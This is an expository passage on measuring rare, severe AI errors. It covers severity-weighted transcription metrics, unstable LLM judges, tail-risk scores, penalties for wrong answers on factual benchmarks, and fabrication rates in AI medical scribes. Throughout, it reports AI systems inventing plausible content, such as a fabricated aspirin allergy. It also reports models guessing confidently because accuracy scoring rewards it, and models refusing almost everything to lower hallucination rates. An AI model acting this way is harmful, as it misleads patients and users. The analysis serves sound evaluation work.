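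SITAR can reverse a WER ranking too. On the LibriSpeech audiobooks, Whisper small had a higher WER than Meta's wav2vec2-large (4.0% against 2.9%) but a better SITAR score (0.105 against 0.134).

### Weighting by how easily a reader could repair the error

Nguyen and Zang define severity by whether a reader could notice an error and work out the correct text. Their metric, semCER, is a weighted character error rate for text read from images:

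semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m

where q is the number of character edits, m is the number of characters in the reference and each s is a severity between 0 and 1. A language model rates each edit from 0, for a cosmetic change, to 4, for a false text that reads perfectly. If it gives level k a probability of p(k), the severity is

s = Σ (k / 4) × p(k)

In one example, a line of 35 characters has six edits, so its character error rate is 17.1%. The severities of those edits add up to only 1.90, so its semCER is 5.4%.

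This definition suits fabrications, since a fluent invented sentence gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong. The average English edit in their data had a severity of 0.26. If A's and B's ordinary errors had that severity and B's fabricated words had the maximum of 1, a fabricated word would cost about four times as much as an ordinary one. A would then score 1.82 and B 1.92, so B would lose. (This is only a rough guide, because the 0.26 is for characters in scanned text.)

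Severity can't exceed 1, so semCER can only discount mild errors, and a fabricated sentence never counts for more than it does under the plain character error rate. The rubric also doesn't account for the consequences of believing an error. Its examples of level 4 errors include a meeting moved from 3pm to 8pm, which is hard to detect but would usually do far less damage than an invented crime.

Nguyen and Zang still recommend the ordinary character error rate, after standard cleaning, for scoring whole transcriptions. Their severities are more useful for deciding which errors to check. When they sorted individual errors by severity, the top 10% contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the readers' own top 10%. Sorting by each error's share of the character error rate gave 29% to 55%. Severity also helped to choose between transcriptions of the same line when semCER and the cleaned character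 error rate disagreed. English readers sided with semCER on 71% of these pairs and with the cleaned character error rate on 58%, while Chinese readers did so on 78% and 60%. Vietnamese readers sided with each metric about equally often.

### Who sets the weights?

Nobody has measured how many ordinary errors are as serious as one invented diagnosis. Translation researchers have partly avoided the question by choosing weights that give stable rankings. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people grade translations, tried several combinations of weights and checked whether the systems' ranking stayed the same when the researchers resampled the data. It dropped the "critical" category because the definition of a critical error often depends on context.

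*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of error weights by measuring the correlation between the rankings from two random samples. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave a correlation of 0.27. Raising the critical weight to 15 or 25 reduced the correlation to about 0.05.

Stable rankings are useful, but they don't show that the weights match the harm. Choosing weights for stability also tends to favour low weights for rare errors. A test of 1,000 utterances with a true fabrication rate of 1% will contain about ten fabrications, typically give or take three. If the fabrications make up most of the score, chance alone will often move it by nearly a third. A tester who wants the score to reflect rare, severe errors has to accept a noisier score or run a larger test.

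The exact weights sometimes matter less than the choice of what to count. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice agents, AI systems that act on spoken requests, in situations where the sound of a call should change what the agent does. Its risk score gave dangers to life a weight of 10, financial losses 5, harm to vulnerable customers 4, privacy or compliance problems 2 and poor service 1. Changing the weights to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 did not change the agents' ranking.

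Changing the penalty for caution did affect the ranking. The metric penalized asking a question or passing the call to a person only a tenth as much as an unsafe action. One agent, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed a protective response, and it ranked among the three safest although it was right only 9% of the time. A transcription metric that penalized fabrications heavily and omissions lightly would likewise favour a system that left out difficult speech.

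A tester can also publish the break-even weight and let readers decide. In the first example, anyone who thinks a fabricated word is more than twice as bad as an ordinary error should choose system A. This works well for two systems but is unwieldy for a leaderboard of 86.

### Are the judges stable?

When a language model sets the severity weights, changing the model can change the score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models as graders of student essays. Two models whose marks correlated equally well with human marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Moving to a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

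Averaging several answers from the same judge made its marks more stable but no more accurate. Comparing its marks with human marks on 30 to 100 essays, then correcting for the difference, removed most of the error that such a correction could remove.

Individual ratings also vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had each judge rate the same answers ten times with some randomness in its output. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for the same answer.

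The doctors' study shows how much the choice of model matters for speech. Over five runs with the final instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions had been tuned for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the other models might do better with instructions tuned for them.

The provider replaced the model behind Nguyen and Zang's judge partway through their work. They had decided before the test that semCER should significantly beat the cleaned character error rate in at least two languages on pairs whose remaining errors were small. semCER met this criterion with the severities they report but not with the earlier ones, which gave it a lead of 16 points in English instead of 23. Part of the difference came from how they handled edits the judge could not decide on. They have since released a small model with fixed weights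 that ranks errors in the same order as the judge in nine out of ten pairs where the errors clearly differ in severity.

An unstable judge distorts the results less when it scores all the systems at the same time, because the ranking stays the same if it is twice as harsh with every system. It is riskier to compare this year's score with last year's, or to use any rule that depends on an absolute level of severity.

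### Measuring the worst cases

A weighted mean can hide a rare, severe error even when that error has a large weight. Suppose an invented diagnosis counts as much as 500 ordinary errors and occurs once in 100,000 words. It adds 0.5 percentage points to the weighted error rate. A system that invents diagnoses this often will still score better than one that never does if its ordinary error rate is 0.6 points lower.

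That is the wrong result for a buyer who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes. SITAR has a similar problem when users average it over a test. One outcome-changing error in a hundred utterances adds less than 0.01 to the average, and an utterance with such an error counts only twice as much as one with a tier 1 error.

The simplest tail measure is a high quantile, which financial analysts call value at risk (VaR). For a level α, such as 95%, it is the smallest amount of harm that at least a share α of the recordings do not exceed:

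VaR(α) = min{x : P(harm ≤ x) ≥ α}

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. With 100 recordings and α = 95%, it is the average harm in the five worst recordings.

Here are three systems, each tested on 100 recordings, with harm measured in ordinary errors:

| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per recording | 90 at 1, 10 at 10 | 99 at 1, 1 at 91 | 95 at 1, 5 at 19 |
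| Mean | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Worst recording | 10 | 91 | 19 |

The means are identical. The quantile makes D look as safe as E and safer than C, because D's catastrophe is rarer than 5% and falls beyond the cut-off. D's quantile would still be 1 if the catastrophe's harm were 9,100 instead of 91. CVaR includes the catastrophe because it averages the worst 5% of outcomes. For D, this gives (91 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 19, and C now ranks as the safest.

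But CVaR is also an average, and its result depends on the fraction of recordings it covers. For the worst 10%, C, D and E all score 10, so CVaR cannot distinguish one recording with a harm of 91 from five with a harm of 19. For the worst 1%, C, D and E score 10, 91 and 19.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive questions. Three language models, two of them among the eleven, scored each answer for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean harm score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower average over its worst 5% of answers (3.50 against 3.78).

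Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide such differences in the worst cases. In their results, however, only this pair of models swaps ranks between the two measures. The other nine keep the same rank, so the mean was nearly as good a guide to the order.

(Their formula defines CVaR as the average of all results at or above the quantile. That works when few results are tied. For system D it would include all 100 recordings and give 1.9, so a tester with many identical scores should average exactly the worst 5%.)

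Tail measures also need a lot of data, since a 300-recording test has only 15 recordings in its worst 5%. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that complete runs of language models on multi-step tasks seldom reach the situations that cause the worst outcomes, so testers spend most of their budget on uneventful runs. It proposes estimating which steps contribute most to the uncertainty about the worst cases and testing those steps more often.

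In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful answers more often, and use them to estimate how often the original would produce the same answers. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. They note that even rare failures will happen when people query a model billions of times a day. Rare failures would also add up in transcription, though on a smaller scale. If one in 100,000 of Nabla's estimated 7 million medical visits led to a severe fabrication, 70 visits would be affected.

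### A separate limit on severe errors

A buyer can also reject any system that makes severe errors too often and rank the rest by WER, so that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for severe errors. If no recording may have a harm above 50, system D fails and C and E pass, even though D and E have the same CVaR.

The limit also removes the need to choose an exact weight. System B from the first example invents one sentence per 6,000 words. With segments of about 49 words, as in the second Whisper audit, that is about one segment in 120. If those sentences are severe, B fails a limit of one in 1,000 whether a fabricated word is weighted two or fifty times as heavily as an ordinary error. Someone still has to decide what counts as severe, and if that judge's standards drift, the same system could pass at one time and fail at another.

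Abhishek and colleagues propose a related rule: accept only models whose CVaR is below a chosen ceiling. This rule uses more of the distribution than a count of severe errors does, but several merely bad answers can offset one terrible answer.

A limit on severe errors needs a stated maximum rate and a test large enough to check it. If the rule is only "no severe errors in testing", a vendor can pass by testing less. A system that makes a severe error in one of every 1,000 recordings has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300. Showing that the true rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent recordings if none contains a severe error, and more if any do.

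Empty transcripts would pass any limit on fabrications, so the buyer also needs a limit on omissions or a maximum WER well below 100%.

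## Accuracy scores and confident wrong answers in language models

Most tests of factual knowledge report accuracy, the share of questions a language model answers correctly. "I don't know" and a confident falsehood both score zero, so two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods.

SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of about 4,000 short factual questions, makes the difference visible because it has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year:

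| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted answers | 46% | 24% |

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another OpenAI document, has almost the same figures for o4-mini: 23.4% correct and 75.0% wrong.

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the more cautious model, but for every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and got only two more right. The more cautious model could have matched its accuracy by guessing on the 52 questions it didn't answer and getting two of them right.

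### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps to keep models guessing. Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability p of being right. With one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, its expected score is

- p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p for answering
- 0 for abstaining

Under accuracy scoring, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Those odds are far too low to justify telling someone the date, but guessing on thousands of such questions still earns a few points.

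Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair one with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could still score lower than a partly invented answer. The researchers conclude that adding another hallucination test will do little to reduce hallucinations as long as the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

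It is less clear how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. The argument depends on developers training or choosing models to do well on these tests, which is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules. Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with that instruction, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

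WER creates a similar incentive to guess. If a recogniser can't identify a word, leaving it out counts as one deletion and guessing wrongly counts as one substitution, so a one-word guess never scores worse than a gap. The incentive disappears when nobody spoke, because any word then counts as an insertion, while an empty transcript has no errors.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then has an expected score of

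p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If the tester wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident, the right-hand side must equal t. Solving for the penalty gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% confident has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points if it answers. One that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which looks like a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

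With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51. The penalty would have to be below 2/49, or about 0.04, for o4-mini to score higher. Preferring o4-mini on these figures therefore means treating one correct answer as offsetting about 25 wrong ones.

Taking marks off for wrong answers is an old practice, used in India's JEE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the way AI researchers have used such penalties. The first is to add them to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. The second is to state the threshold in every question, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. A model tuned for one level of caution will do badly at another if the penalty is hidden, but stating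 it could allow one model to be the best at every level. Testers could also vary the threshold t to see whether the model answers more or less often as it should.

### AA-Omniscience

The most prominent test with a penalty for wrong answers is probably AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its first version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no search tools. Their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't give the size of the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues would want them to include.

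A second language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, then

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This is a penalty of 1, so answering pays only above 50% confidence. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

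hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures what the model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer.

In the first round of results, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy of the 36 models tested, at 39%. The hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Multiplying these rates by the 61% of questions that each model failed to get right gives about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5, a difference that an accuracy ranking would not show.

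### Results from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and released version 1.1 in October 2026. The next table covers four leading models, each run at the highest effort setting the firm reports for it. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
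|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 66% or more* | 20 or fewer* | 46 or more* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65%* | 17* | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 59%* | 5* | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% or less* | 2 to 4* | 46 or less* |

Artificial Analysis reports Astra's hallucination rate in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Opus 5.5's in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rates for the two Gemini models and the published index scores are on its benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

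The starred figures are calculations. If A is accuracy, h the hallucination rate and s the index divided by 100, then s = A − h(1 − A), so

A = (s + h) / (1 + h)

Opus 5.5's accuracy works out to (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or about 65%. The limits for Argon follow from its absence from the top three index scores, the lowest of which was 46. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have been at least 66%, Opus 5.5's best result.

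None of these pairs is exactly tied, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 are. Astra and Opus 5.5 may be close in accuracy, but their hallucination rates are also fairly close. Carbon has a far lower hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but it also gets about seven fewer questions in a hundred right. Most of its reliability seems to come from declining to answer, since it left about 37% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about 17% for Opus 5.5.

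Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests. In November, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59. A buyer who saw only those scores would not learn that one model gives almost four times as many wrong answers to hard factual questions as the other. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests, so its penalty for wrong answers does affect the overall score. But if all nine had equal weight, Carbon's six-point lead on AA-Omniscience would add only about two thirds of a point to its overall score.

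Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best index score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. The best score is now at least 54, on harder questions. This is partly because models are better at abstaining, but they also know more. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, which Claude Fable 5.1 scored just before its successor came out.

Newer models have already replaced some of these models. Constantin (2026) reported on 19 November, in *3x the speed and 60% of the cost*, that Google has replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app, so Argon's 4% may not describe what people using the app now get.

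### Reading a "hallucination rate"

The rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and about 40% incorrectly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news summary, gives the model's rate as 88% and wrongly describes it as a share of all answers, which would bring the total of right and wrong answers to 142%.

Other publishers use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. In the gpt-oss model card, it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which gives o4-mini a rate of 75%. The AA-Omniscience formula would give 98%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Neither figure is comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes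 from a different measure on deliberately difficult questions.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers, even when the rates are calculated with the same formula. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and index score imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. But Fable 5.1 gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus, even though Fable's questions were harder. Fable 5.1 failed on fewer questions, but a larger share of its failures were wrong guesses. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are a better measure of how often a model gives false answers.

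### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that a wrong answer does, but that depends on the question, the application and the user. The choice matters a good deal for current models. These are the scores that three of them would get with different penalties, assuming that their answers stayed the same:

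| Penalty | Confidence needed | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 68 | 65 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 50% | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 13 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first of the three models on accuracy but last on the published index. At a penalty of 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible milder version, the three score almost the same. Argon would rank above Carbon only if the penalty were about four or more.

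Accuracy isn't a neutral measure, because it sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero. Few people would choose that penalty for medical or legal questions. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions would be more useful, because readers could then calculate the score for any penalty. This calculation assumes that the answers stay the same, which is a limitation because a model told the penalty might answer more or fewer questions.

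A penalty also makes less sense for some tasks than for others. In its launch post for the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other tasks, such as writing new software features. Kalai and colleagues want penalties on coding tests too. Whether a penalty makes sense probably depends on how easily the user can spot a failure. A wrong patch that passes its tests is harder to spot, so it is more like a confident false answer than a patch that fails them and wastes a little time.

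### Models that abstain too much

A model that refused every question would score zero on the index. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025, but every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The best scores are now around 50, so a score of zero would be far below the top.

A model can get a perfect hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question. In September, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the test was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual questions.

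The index also treats an abstention as free, which is often wrong. A person who asks a question and gets no answer has to look elsewhere or go without. If an abstention costs b points, answering is worthwhile when p − λ(1 − p) > −b, and the threshold becomes

p > (λ − b) / (1 + λ)

With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, charging one point for an abstention lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. This charge, b, should be low for a model that can search the web, because "I don't know" can lead to a lookup. Kalai and colleagues note that even with search, right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing convincing.

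"I don't know" is also a crude way to express doubt. A model might instead answer that someone was born in autumn, or offer two candidates and note that it is unsure. Under the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, an answer that says "I don't know" and then lists possibilities counts as not attempted, even if one of them is correct. This avoids penalizing honest hedging but gives no credit for useful partial knowledge.

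### Wrong answers of different severity

AA-Omniscience gives every wrong answer the same penalty. In one of its grading examples, the question is which release of the NumPy software library introduced a feature. The right answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as incorrect. In another example, a model puts the farm in a court case in the wrong county. Each error loses the model one point, as would a dangerous mistake about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal. They call the proposal a "false trichotomy" because it sorts answers only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know".

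The penalty therefore corrects one fault of accuracy, but the index, like WER, still counts every error equally, however much harm it does. Two models with the same index score and the same number of wrong answers could still differ in how harmful those answers are. Adding severity weights to the formula could address this, but it would raise the same problem of who sets them.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, is stricter. In version 1.1, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to a limit on severe errors than to a points deduction for them.

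### Where the parallel with speech ends

Word error rate (WER) hides fabrications because they are rare, but wrong answers on these tests are common. o4-mini answered three quarters of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, reports average hallucination rates from 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85% for GPT-5-nano, both now older models. With web search, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 84% to 30% on research questions but rose from 26% to 29% on coding questions.

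Theory also predicts frequent errors, at least in models that have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain.

Accuracy hides these errors because it counts them together with abstentions. This is much easier to fix than rarity, since the grader only has to record which answers were wrong and which were missing. The test can also be much smaller. By the formula used earlier for fabrication rates, about 90 questions per model would usually be enough to detect the difference between Opus 5.5's 17% and Carbon's 5%, whereas rare fabrications require thousands of utterances.

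A model that answers a factual question wrongly may be repeating an error from its training data rather than fabricating. A listener can check a transcript against the recording to see whether the words have any basis, but a factual question comes with no such input. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses a definition of hallucination closer to the one for speech. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

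The difference in frequency may be partly due to the tests. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and most people ask chatbots easier things. If wrong answers in everyday use are closer to the 2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, they are almost as rare as Whisper's fabrications, and comparing two models would again take thousands of answers.

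## Rare severe fabrications in medical notes and other long outputs

Of the tasks language models do, writing clinical notes is probably the most like transcription, because a grader can check a note against the consultation it summarises. AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the doctor to sign. The scribe can introduce a fabrication while transcribing or drafting.

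Published error rates for such notes range from 1.47% to 96.5%, mostly because researchers differ in what they count and how strictly they judge it.

### Errors per sentence

The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had 50 doctors check 450 notes, most of them on mock consultations from PriMock57. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, wrote nearly all the notes. The doctors checked in both directions:

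- They compared each sentence of the note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it.
- They compared each sentence of the transcript with the note and marked an omission if the sentence was clinically relevant and missing.
- They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it.

Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

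| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Only 82 of the 191 unsupported sentences were fabrications in the narrow sense. Another 56 negated something clinically relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated.

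An unsupported sentence was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences. The two percentages also have different denominators. The denominator for the omission rate is every sentence of the transcript, including any small talk that no note should contain, so the rate understates how much of the relevant content was left out.

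The 1.47% also pools 18 set-ups of 25 notes each, so it isn't the rate of any one system. In one set-up, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. In another, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The list was meant to help, but this set-up produced 54 unsupported sentences, over a quarter of the total. A set-up with a structured prompt and no list produced nine.

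All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from its product. They conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers, but the human figures come from a different study. In their own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported sentences and fewer omissions than the AI-generated notes.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error is usually more useful than the share of sentences. The 450 notes averaged 28.9 sentences. If each sentence has the same independent probability p of containing an error, the formula used earlier for repeated runs also gives the probability that a note of s sentences contains at least one:

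1 − (1 − p)^s

With p = 1.47% and s = 28.9, this is about 35%. For major errors, p is 84/12,999, or 0.65%, and the result is about 17%. The same calculation applies to any long output:

| Error rate per sentence | 10 sentences | 29 sentences | 100 sentences | 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.65% | 6% | 17% | 48% | 86% |
| 1.47% | 14% | 35% | 77% | 99% |

For 99% of 29-sentence notes to be free of major unsupported sentences, only about one sentence in 2,900 could be of that kind. The rate in this study was roughly nineteen times higher.

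Independence is a strong assumption, since errors tend to gather in difficult consultations. There is an exact relation that doesn't need it:

share of notes with an error = (errors per note) / (errors per affected note)

The study found 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. The fact-list set-up produced 54 of them in at most 25 notes, so even if every other error was in a separate note, no more than 36% of notes were affected. If each affected note had three errors, the share would be 14%.

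Surveys of the field sometimes mix error rates measured in different units. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues and is probably theirs, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rate per summary. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

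### One note in three

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) count whole notes. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 came from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench, a collection of American encounters. The researchers wrote the other 40. None involved a real patient.

They counted errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
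2. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed those 5,898, with instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject.
3. Where the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

This left 618 findings in 177 of the notes (31.3%). That percentage isn't a fabrication rate, because only 181 findings (29%) were additions. The rest were mostly wrong details, omissions and text in the wrong place.

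Some of the additions look much like Whisper's behaviour on silence. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, a different scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In each case, information that notes normally contain was missing from the recording, and the software filled the gap with something plausible.

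The researchers then tested how much the headline result depends on their own rule. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, this time telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model and the evidence were the same as before.

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
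|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"One note in three" is therefore close to what one strict reviewer finds. An equally strict reviewer from another company would have put the figure at more than one in two, and a lenient reviewer would have put it at nearly every note.

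Two clinicians also checked the count, but their answers don't settle which standard is right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had mixed in 13 other findings that the strict reviewers had rated important and then rejected, and the two clinicians accepted all 13. Either the strict reviewers reject many genuine errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. Fox and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

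Their data can also be used to check whether errors occur independently. The twelve readings often found the same error more than once, and by the researchers' main estimate, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Spread at random, that many errors would have affected 37% of notes, close to the actual share of about a third. On that estimate, errors cluster only mildly and the simple formula isn't far off. Other ways of grouping the findings give up to 529 distinct errors, which would mean much more clustering. If all 618 findings were distinct, random spread would have affected about 67% of notes, twice the actual share.

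Two of the scribes had similar error rates, with errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of notes, but the kinds of errors they made differed more. The second had 31 findings in which the note presented a patient's account as an examination and 40 invented calendar dates, compared with 11 and 4 for the first. The third scribe had the lowest rate, 21.3%, but it was the only one with a cluster of findings in which the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because the third received transcripts and the other two received audio. These are also raw findings from a small number of consultations, so repeated counting may exaggerate the differences.

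### Errors in practice

There is less evidence from real clinics. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. Nineteen of those 356 notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physicians rated as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. If the 356 were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes had such an error before review. The true number may be higher, since physicians grading their own notes can miss errors.

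Ontario's auditor general examined tests of the province's 20 approved scribe vendors. According to SmarterArticles, nine of the systems fabricated information, such as referrals that had not happened, and twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated conversations. The share of vendors that fabricated is therefore a poor guide to how many notes contain fabrications. About nine failures would be expected if all 20 scribes fabricated in a quarter of their notes, since each would have a 44% chance of doing so at least once in two notes, but nine would also fail if those nine always fabricated and the other eleven never did.

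*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to send in. These can't give an error rate, but several patients had noticed errors that staff had missed. One, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary and had it corrected.

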